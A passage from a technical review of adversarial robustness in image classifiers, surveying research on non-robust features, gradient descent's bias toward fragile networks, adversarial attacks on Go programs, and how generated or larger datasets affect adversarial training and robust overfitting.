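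In a harder second version, all images of a class receive the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would get every test image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal images. As a check, Ilyas and colleagues computed the CIFAR-10 alterations with an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

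The relabelling experiment establishes that networks use fragile, predictive patterns, but it doesn't by itself rule out that more data would have made the first network less fragile. Ilyas and colleagues contrast their result with the 2018 account, arguing that if vulnerability came only from having too few examples, attacked images shouldn't work as training examples of the class they imitate. The Gaussian model suggests that this contrast is weaker than it looks. At the earlier noise level of 4.8, the weights a learner gets from one example have the right sign in about 58% of the coordinates. Suppose someone shifts a very large number of fresh examples by 0.25 along those signs, in a random direction each time, and labels each example by its direction. A second learner that averages these relabelled examples would classify about 97% of ordinary examples correctly. The first learner is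 vulnerable because it had too little data, yet the perturbations that fool it generalise.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust without using additional images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last internal layer. The adjusted image keeps the features that this network uses, and any other features should no longer predict the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one.

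| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, changes up to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

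Removing information from the dataset raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller perturbation length. But standard training on the filtered images doesn't replace adversarial training, and it hardly helps at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. At that radius, Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% after standard training on filtered images and 61.6% after adversarial training. At 3/255, the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%.

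Researchers disagree about the reason for this difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) treats it as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the new network had again learned non-robust features, from images that were supposed to be free of them. That fits a hypothesis in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Nobody could filter those out without removing the animal, so a network would have to learn not to depend on them too heavily.

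Some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data. To identify them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the first network also changed the outputs of the others. If those outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. They scored the change on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between photographs of the two classes involved. At a radius of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. At 8/255, the usual radius, only 0.2% did, so attacks on standard networks at that radius work almost entirely through patterns that all the copies have learned.

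Robust training has to discard non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues also expect it to need more data, which is consistent with Prach and Lampert's experiments on faint directions. This account is compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues, but the two explain different things. Non-robust features explain a standard network's 0% accuracy under attack, while sample complexity may explain why robust training is so demanding.

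### Gradient descent can pass over a robust solution

In the example with 72 strong coordinates, the robust classifier was slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs, so standard training favored a less robust one. Standard training can also produce a fragile network when a robust one is just as accurate. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved this for a family of simple problems in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*.

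The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster centre has length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are almost at right angles to each other. There are two labels, and all examples in a cluster have the same one. The network has a single hidden layer, where each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

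Many settings of the weights fit such data perfectly, and gradient flow favours some of them. According to an earlier theorem, once the network classifies all its training examples correctly with a small enough loss, its weights θ approach a direction that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

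where $N_\theta(x)$ is the network's output. Roughly, training looks for small weights that still give every example a safety margin. That sounds like a recipe for robustness, but the margin is in the network's output, and a large output margin can go with a short distance to the boundary in input space.

A robust network exists for these data. It has one unit per cluster, each active only near its own cluster, and only a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ can change its answer on a typical example. Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to non-robust networks instead. If both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes every network that satisfies the conditions misclassify almost every new example. The attacker subtracts the perturbation from positive examples and adds it to negative ones.

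If the data form 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with centres exactly at right angles and negligible noise, the network with one unit per cluster withstands any change shorter than about 28. A linear classifier that adds up all 100 centres, each with the sign of its label, also classifies every example correctly, but it responds to all 100 centre directions at once. An attacker can therefore fool it by pushing a little against each of them, with a total length of only about 5.5. The proof shows that trained networks, although they aren't linear, are sensitive to all the clusters in much the same way.

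Neither more data nor a wider network removes the problem. The theorem requires about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster, and it still holds when the number of examples grows faster than any fixed power of $d$. Standard training fails to use these data, even though they are sufficient for robustness. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$.

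This result is stronger than the main theorem of *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). That theorem requires fewer training examples than dimensions and concerns attacks on the training examples themselves, so a small dataset could still have been to blame. The paper's experiments already suggested otherwise, since the same small perturbation also worked on much larger datasets.

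*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the network learns only the two labels, it reaches the fragile solution, in which each unit's weights approach an average of all the cluster centres with one label. If the network instead learns which cluster each example belongs to, each unit comes to represent one cluster and, in this setting, the network becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor.

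They also tried this on photographs by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one network with the two group labels and another with all ten class labels, then tested both on telling the groups apart. The network trained with ten labels was more robust, although both had seen the same images. More information about each image can evidently help, even without more images. Ten labels are still far from enough, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are trained with ten and fail almost completely at 8/255.

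These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, data in nearly perpendicular clusters, and changes measured by their straight-line length. Photographs of cats don't form a few such clusters. The theorems do prove that a standard learner can be vulnerable even when it has more than enough data to be robust. They don't establish how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from this bias and how much comes from fragile features that improve its accuracy.

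### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Of all possible images, which ones would a network confidently call a cat? They define this set as all images to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To draw a sample, they start from random noise and follow the gradient, raising the probability of "cat" until it passes the threshold. They repeat this many times and estimate the dimension of the set by its participation ratio,

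$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $m$.

| Images | Dimensions available | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Confident images of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
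| Confident images of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Confident images of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| Confident images of CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

The set of images that CLIP matches to a text had the same dimension for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because such sets extend in almost every direction. This brings them close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension that lay further from random images.

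More photographs alone might not make a network less vulnerable, because photographs of a class vary in relatively few directions. Additional photographs give the network more information about those directions but very little about the rest of image space, where standard training leaves its behaviour unconstrained.

It would be unfair, though, to read 3,060 versus 10 as a comparison between machines and people, because the photographs in a dataset are only a small part of what a person would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings, grainy pictures and pictures with odd colours. Strictly speaking, the set of images a person would accept even has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a picture of a cat is still recognisable when every colour value changes slightly and independently.

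Such additions raise the participation ratio less than they raise a strict count of dimensions. Adding noise to the photographs, spread evenly over all 3,072 values and with as much total variance as the photographs themselves, raises the ratio only from 10 to about 40, so grainy pictures alone wouldn't close the gap. But nobody has sampled the full range of images that people would call a cat, so its participation ratio is unknown.

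The sampling method also inflates the dimension measured for the network. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a small change turns noise into an image that the network confidently labels "cat", the samples are still mostly noise, so their dimension stays close to that of noise. If the network requires a larger change, the noise raises their dimension less. The dimension and the distance from random images therefore partly measure the same thing, which makes the correlation between them less surprising than it seems.

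CLIP has an additional mismatch because its set excludes typical photographs, such as an ordinary photograph of a cat. To be in the set, an image needs a similarity to the caption of at least 0.6, but photographs typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25.

None of these objections changes the finding that nearly all the sampled images look like noise to a person, yet the standard networks classify them as cats with more than 90% confidence. Even a generous definition of the human set would exclude these images. Salvatore and colleagues don't see this as conflicting with the 2018 theorem. They suggest that adding generated data to adversarial training helps because it brings a network's set closer to the real images.

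### Unlimited data: spheres and Go

Artificial tasks can supply unlimited training examples, so a model's vulnerability on them can't be blamed on a shortage of data. With photographs, one can always argue that even a few billion are too few.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A perfect, robust classifier for this task is easy to write down, since it only needs to compute the distance from the centre. They trained the network on 50 million points, none repeated, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. When they searched for mistakes by following the gradient along the sphere, they still found some close to typical points.

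High-dimensional geometry makes adversarial vulnerability almost unavoidable for a classifier that makes any errors. Of all the regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap stays furthest from the other points. In 500 dimensions, if the errors fill a cap that covers one part in 100 million of the sphere, a typical point is still only about 0.25 away from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Increasing that distance to 0.5 would require an error rate of about $10^{-33}$. More data reduces the error rate, but robustness improves extremely slowly as a result.

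The spheres example shows that a standard learner can have practically unlimited data, well-separated classes and no measurable test error, and still be vulnerable. This result may not apply to images, because photographs aren't spread evenly in all directions as points on a sphere are. Ilyas and colleagues also object that such arguments can't fully explain what happens in practice, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on real images.

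Go programs are a more realistic case. KataGo, one of the strongest, learns by playing millions of games against itself, so its training data is limited only by computing power. Its training also includes an opponent that tries to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo. Human amateurs can easily beat this second program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its most effective method is to let KataGo surround a group of stones with a ring-shaped group, then capture the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

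Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions of this kind, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

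KataGo was vulnerable because playing against itself rarely produced the positions an attacker would seek out, clearly not because it had too little data. An image attacker has much less freedom than a Go attacker, which chooses every one of its moves in a long game. The image attacker must stay within ε of a given photograph, and adversarial training searches exactly that region at every step. The failed defences in Go are therefore a poor guide to what adversarial training can achieve within a fixed radius, though they are more relevant to attacks that go outside it.

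## What extra data adds to adversarial training

If models are vulnerable because they have too little training data, more images should raise the robust accuracy of models trained on attacked images. This is the data-shortage explanation's clearest prediction, and it holds on CIFAR-10, where extra images raise robust accuracy by roughly 9 to 14 points, depending on what else changes. But the largest gains came from images made by generative models that had seen only CIFAR-10's original 50,000 photographs, which makes it harder to say what was scarce.

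### The same networks with different data

The record holders of different years differ in architecture as well as data, but RobustBench has enough entries to compare networks of the same design in two sizes, WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) and WideResNet-70-16 (267 million). The generated data came from two diffusion models, DDPM (2020) and its successor EDM (2022), which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps.

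| Images added to the original 50,000 | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| 50 million from EDM | 67.17% | 70.69% |

RobustBench has no comparable entry for the smaller network without added data, so its figure is an average over ten training runs by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They also trained the two networks with 100 million DDPM images. The EDM results are from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

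Under attack, the larger network is 2.2 to 3.5 points more accurate than the smaller one in every row, while the extra data add almost 13 points for the smaller network and 13.55 for the larger one. The larger network's clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% in the first row to 93.25% in the last, so the gap between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack shrank only from 28.15 to 22.56 points. More than half of its improvement under attack came with a general improvement in classification.

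Not all of the rise is due to data, because three other things changed between the rows:

- **Training length.** An epoch here means 50,000 training images, however large the dataset is. The larger network trained for 200 epochs without added data, 800 with the first million DDPM images, and 2,000 in both the 100 million and the 50 million rows.
- **Augmentation.** *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports a gain of 2.87 points over a 57.20% baseline with no added data. It combines altered copies of the training images (for example, with a patch of one image pasted into another) with a running average of the network's weights. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the source of the 64.20% entry, relies on the same combination, so part of the step from 57.14% to 64.20% probably has nothing to do with data.
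- **Generator quality.** With a million images, 800 epochs and the same batch size, the smaller network reached 60.73% on DDPM images and 63.96% on EDM images.

Two comparisons avoid most of these problems because, in each, the same researchers trained the smaller network with and without generated images, using nearly the same recipe. Gowal and colleagues gained 6.29 points from a million DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues gained 8.98 points from a million EDM images. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. So about nine points is a fair estimate of what generated data alone can add to this network without longer training.

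### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Before generated data became common, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of new photographs. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of search-engine results that its owners have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images. Most of its pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and their search keywords are poor labels. Carmon and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

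1. Remove every image that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test image.
2. Train a network to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these", and keep the 50,000 images it assigns most confidently to each of the ten.
3. Train another network in the standard way on CIFAR-10 and let it label the 500,000 new images. This network is right on 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images.
4. Adversarially train a WideResNet-28-10 on the old and new images together.

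Carmon and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 plus extra data, and it reached a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 54.1% for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They measured both figures with a PGD attack they had tuned themselves. AutoAttack, which appeared later, lowers the 62.5% to 59.53%.

Adding the 500,000 images to standard training raised the network's clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and its robust accuracy was 0%. In adversarial training, the same images added about eight points to robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues predicted this asymmetry. CIFAR-10 is nearly large enough to train this network for clean accuracy, but much too small to train it for robust accuracy.

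The extra images did not need human labels. Carmon and colleagues compared machine labels with true ones on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. At a perturbation radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images alone, 86.0% after adding the extra images with labels from a network, and 86.4% after adding them with their true labels.

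The Gaussian model explains why labels matter so little. In the earlier example with a noise level of 4.8, a classifier learned from one labelled example is already right about 99% of the time on ordinary inputs. If it labels four new examples, it gets all four right about 96% of the time. The learner then has five correctly labelled examples, which cut the robust error from about 48% to about 0.5%. Carmon and colleagues prove more generally that robust learning in this model needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does, and that the extra examples it needs can be unlabelled.

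The extra inputs have to be relevant. When Carmon and colleagues replaced the selected images with 500,000 random ones from the same collection, the gain almost disappeared. With about 80% relevant images, they got nearly the full gain.

### What each tenfold increase brings

Carmon and colleagues found that adding 100,000 of the new images gave about half the benefit of adding 500,000. They describe this as diminishing returns, but the decline looks milder if the 50,000 original images are counted too. The total had to triple to 150,000 for the first half of the gain, then grow 3.7 times to 550,000 for the second half. They could not add many more images because the collection contained few other relevant ones. They also warn against extrapolating, because they had not tuned the training for each amount of data. With 40,000 new images, the network even did slightly worse than their baseline.

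A generator has no such limit. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller network with anywhere from 50,000 to 50 million EDM images, always for 400 epochs. Robust accuracy was 54.37% with none, 58.85% with 100,000, 63.35% with a million and 64.53% with 50 million. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks quickly:

| Increase in generated images | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 7.05 points |
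| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.50 points |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 1.29 points |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.84 points |
| 5 million to 50 million | 0.48 points |

The benefit seems to run out at around a million images. But the last line of the table, for the run with 50 million, gives almost no evidence about the value of data, because the network never saw most of those images. Training lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images, or 20 million in total, of which 70 to 80% were generated. The network therefore saw at most 16 million generated images, including repeats, and never saw at least 34 million of the 50 million.

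A smaller problem is that the step from one million to ten million images changes their quality as well as their number. Wang and colleagues selected the one million from five million, keeping those that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but did not filter the larger sets.

Comparisons at a fixed training length understate the benefit of generated images. With 20 million EDM images, the smaller network's robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even though Wang and colleagues kept the best version of the network from each run. Longer training helps only when there are enough different images to train on, so it makes little sense to credit the extra 3.6 points to computation or data alone.

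Returns diminish much more slowly if training grows along with the data. The larger network reached 65.54% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with five million and 800 epochs, and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000 epochs. The gain per tenfold increase in images was 3.4 points over the first step and 2.8 over the second. Adding images evidently helps less when the generator is worse. With images from DDPM, the worse generator, going from one million to 100 million added 2.65 points for the smaller network, or 1.3 per tenfold increase, although the training was five times as long.

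The best result on CIFAR-10 so far used no new data. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the images that Wang and colleagues had generated. It reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The longer run used each of the 50 million generated images only about eight times, so there was more to learn from even this dataset than the earlier networks had learned.

### Missing information and missing examples

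A dataset can be too small in two senses. It may contain too little information, so that the 50,000 images are compatible with several distributions that require different robust classifiers, and no learner could tell which is right. Or it may contain enough information, but the training algorithm needs many more examples to use it. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about missing information, since its lower bound on the number of examples holds for every learner.

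In the Gaussian model, generated data would be useless. A generator trained on one example can only use that example as its estimate of the class centre. If a learner averages a million new examples generated around that estimate, it gets back the weights it started with, and its robust error stays at about 48%.

On CIFAR-10 generated data clearly do help, and the argument from that fact runs as follows:

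1. DDPM and EDM learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and no others. So did the network that labelled the DDPM images.
2. The generated images therefore carry no information about the true distribution beyond what those 50,000 images and the generator's built-in assumptions supply.
3. Adding generated images nevertheless raised robust accuracy on real test photographs by about 9 points with the training length fixed, and by 13.55 points in the larger network with longer training and other changes.
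4. So the 50,000 images, together with the assumptions built into the networks, contained enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 70.69%. Adversarial training on the images alone failed to extract it.

The second premise is a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Write $D$ for the unknown true distribution, $S$ for the training set and $T$ for the generated images. If the generator's design is fixed in advance, $T$ depends on $D$ only through $S$, and

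$$I(D;\,S,T)=I(D;\,S),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Once you have the 50,000 images, the generated ones tell you nothing more about $D$.

The generator, the labelling network and the final classifier together form a single learner, and its only data are the 50,000 images. This learner got past 57%, so the images therefore contain enough information to do so.

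One can object that the generator's design also supplies knowledge. A diffusion model's network treats neighbouring pixels as related and looks for similar patterns across an image, and it is trained to separate images from noise at many noise levels. People developed such designs over years, partly by checking how well they reproduced datasets like CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian model, a designer who knew that the class centre was one of ten given lists of numbers could build a generator that needed only one example. Such knowledge is information about $D$ that reaches the classifier through the generated images.

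Gowal and colleagues provide evidence for the objection. They trained the smaller network with a million images from each of five generative models fitted to the same 50,000 photographs. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Source of the million added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| A Gaussian distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
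| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (a generative adversarial network) | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (a generative adversarial network) | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The Gaussian source reproduces only the average image of a class and the correlations between colour values, and its samples are very blurry. These samples added 0.93 points, while the same number of DDPM images added 6.29. A large number of examples is therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depends on the kind of generator.

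But a generator has to learn what a frog looks like from the 5,000 frogs in the training set, because general assumptions about images don't include that information. DDPM also does more than copy its training images. For each of 10,000 DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues looked for the most similar image among training images, test images and other DDPM images. The closest match was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%. For images made by blending pairs of training images, the shares were 90.34% and 3.91%. DDPM's images resemble photographs outside its training set about as often as those in it, as a substitute for new data should.

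Wu and colleagues found that the original photographs add little to adversarial training once a generator has been trained on them. Against a 40-step PGD attack, a vision transformer trained only on the originals had a robust accuracy of 56.85%, compared with 73.56% for one trained only on generated images. The best mixture, nine parts generated to one part original, reached 73.77%.

These experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the photographs and how much from the generator's design, but robust accuracy rose by more than ten points without any new photographs. The results support the claim that adversarial training, as people practise it, needs far more examples than CIFAR-10 contains. The stronger claim, that the dataset has too little information for robust learning, is false for accuracies up to about 75%, at least for learners with suitable built-in assumptions, but it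 could still be true for higher accuracies.

A diffusion model trains on the same photographs without any attacks, yet it picks up structure that adversarial training misses.

### Where information does run short

Generated images can't replace real ones indefinitely, because a classifier that learns from them also learns the generator's mistakes. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, put a limit on the damage. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)$ be the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier $h$ gets wrong, and let $\tilde D$ be the generator's distribution. Then

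$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le W(D,\tilde D),$$

where $W$ is the average distance one would have to move the images of each class to turn one distribution into the other. Sampling more images makes a classifier's robustness on its training set a better guide to its robustness on the generator's distribution, but it does nothing to $W$. Only a better generator can reduce that, and a better generator needs either better assumptions or more real photographs.

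Robustness learned from generated images can drop sharply on real ones. When Gowal and colleagues trained the smaller network on BigGAN images alone, its robust accuracy was 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real ones. With a million DDPM images, the difference was 5.74 points. FID does not reliably predict which generator will help most. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images were less useful. Sehwag and colleagues likewise found that FID failed to predict how well robustness carries over to real images. They propose instead measuring how well a classifier can tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both.

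An experiment by Wang and colleagues on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, comes close to a direct test of missing information. They trained the smaller network twice, each time for 400 epochs with a million generated images. The image generator had learned only from TinyImageNet's training set for the first run, and from all of ImageNet for the second.

| Generated images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
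|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| 1 million, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| 1 million, generator trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Both versions used the same number of generated images, but the gain was 1.84 points in the first and 9.74 in the second. Here the number of real photographs used to train the generator mattered a great deal. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two generators may differ in quality for other reasons and the proportion of original images in the training data differed. TinyImageNet is also a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have been trained on some of the test images. Still, an effect this large suggests that TinyImageNet lacks information, as one might expect of a dataset with many more classes than CIFAR-10 and far fewer images per class.

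Real photographs also had an advantage on CIFAR-10, at least over images from the older generator, DDPM. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, the larger network reached 66.56% robust accuracy with added photographs and 64.20% with a million DDPM images. The same architecture later reached 67.92% with five million EDM images, but these can't be compared with five million new photographs of the same kind because the source collection doesn't contain that many.

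### A billion images on ImageNet

ImageNet is far larger than CIFAR-10, so it may be less short of data. Gowal and colleagues found early evidence for this when they added five million DDPM-generated images to ImageNet's own and trained a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 4/255 rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%, and the smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing.

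Far larger models and datasets have raised robust accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used their AdvXL method to adversarially train a vision transformer with one billion parameters on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0% at 4/255, up from the previous record of 59.6%. Bunzel's comparison, in which the best-ranked model reaches 62.12%, doesn't rank this one.

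The model's clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.9% for the previous record holder, and the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy fell from 19.3 to 12.9 points. The model was also 70.4% accurate under attacks it had not trained against, which limited the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the whole change to 2 instead of limiting the change to each colour value.

Ordinary adversarial training would take too much computation at this scale, so AdvXL splits training into two stages. In the first and much longer stage, the model trains on pictures shrunk to 84 or 112 pixels a side, with attacks of only one or two steps. In the second, it trains briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so the model learns to match each attacked picture to a representation of its caption from a separate, fixed text model. Even so,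 the largest model took about 15 times as much computation as the previous record holder.

Because model size, data and training length all increased together, the 11.4 points don't measure the effect of data alone. Smaller runs help separate their effects. The figures below are accuracies against a 20-step PGD attack, a weaker test than AutoAttack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web pictures. Each of these larger sets was added to ordinary ImageNet.

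| Model | Largest dataset | Images seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
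| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Only one pair of rows differs only in the data. With ViT-L and 256 million images seen, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, which is ten times as large, added 1.1 points. Part of this gain may come from finer labels, since ImageNet-21K has 19 times as many classes.

The larger dataset also increased the benefit of longer training and larger models. Tripling the length of training on it added another 2.2 points, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues report diminishing gains from longer training on ordinary ImageNet. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K but made no real difference on ImageNet (a loss of 0.2 points). By contrast, model size seemed to matter much more than data in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, but that study mostly compared models that had not been adversarially trained.

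For ViT-H, going from ImageNet to DataComp-1B added 13.4 points. The dataset grew about a thousandfold, an average gain of 4.5 points per tenfold increase, but the model also saw 20 times as many images in the first stage. The single tenfold increase at a fixed training length added a quarter of that average. The smaller WideResNet showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where going from one million to 50 million EDM images added 1.18 points at a fixed 400 epochs and 3.82 points with 1,600 epochs and larger batches.

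The model, the dataset and the training length all change between LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, so the last six points of the table can't be attributed to any one of them. AdvXL also can't show whether the models lacked information or examples, because its billion real images supply both. On ordinary ImageNet, though, a shortage of data was limiting the larger models. Neither extra parameters nor extra training helped them much until they had more images.

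## Why models trained against attack still fail on their training data

If models were vulnerable only because they had too little data, they should resist attacks on the images they trained on and fail only on new ones. A shortage of data can explain the robust generalization gap. The objection is that the rest of the robust test error, which is the robust training error, must have another cause, such as a network that is too small or a training method that fails to find the best solution.

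The strength of this objection depends on the size of the training set. Networks trained for a long time on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 images make almost no such errors, but networks trained on tens of millions of images make many.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can fall if training continues too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every dataset they tried. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a tenth after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, while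 robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Clean accuracy on test images improved slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

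The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training an existing ResNet-50 instead of starting from scratch, and its robust accuracy still varied by about nine points over the last few epochs.

The decline is worse at larger radii. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a milder decline on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 than at the usual 8/255. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the robust generalization gap widens with the radius. This is expected under the Gaussian model, where the amount of data required grows with ε².

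Rice and colleagues also tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. Early stopping, which ended training at the best point as judged on 1,000 held-out images, gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%. When training ran to the end, penalizing large weights, masking part of each image, and blending pairs of images gave between 44.8% and 51.2%. Only early stopping combined with the 500,000 extra photographs of Carmon and colleagues clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

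Robust overfitting complicates the objection. Further training would remove a network's errors on attacked training images but make it worse on new images, so researchers usually keep the network from its best epoch. That network can misclassify many attacked training images simply because training stopped before it had fitted them.

### Memorised images

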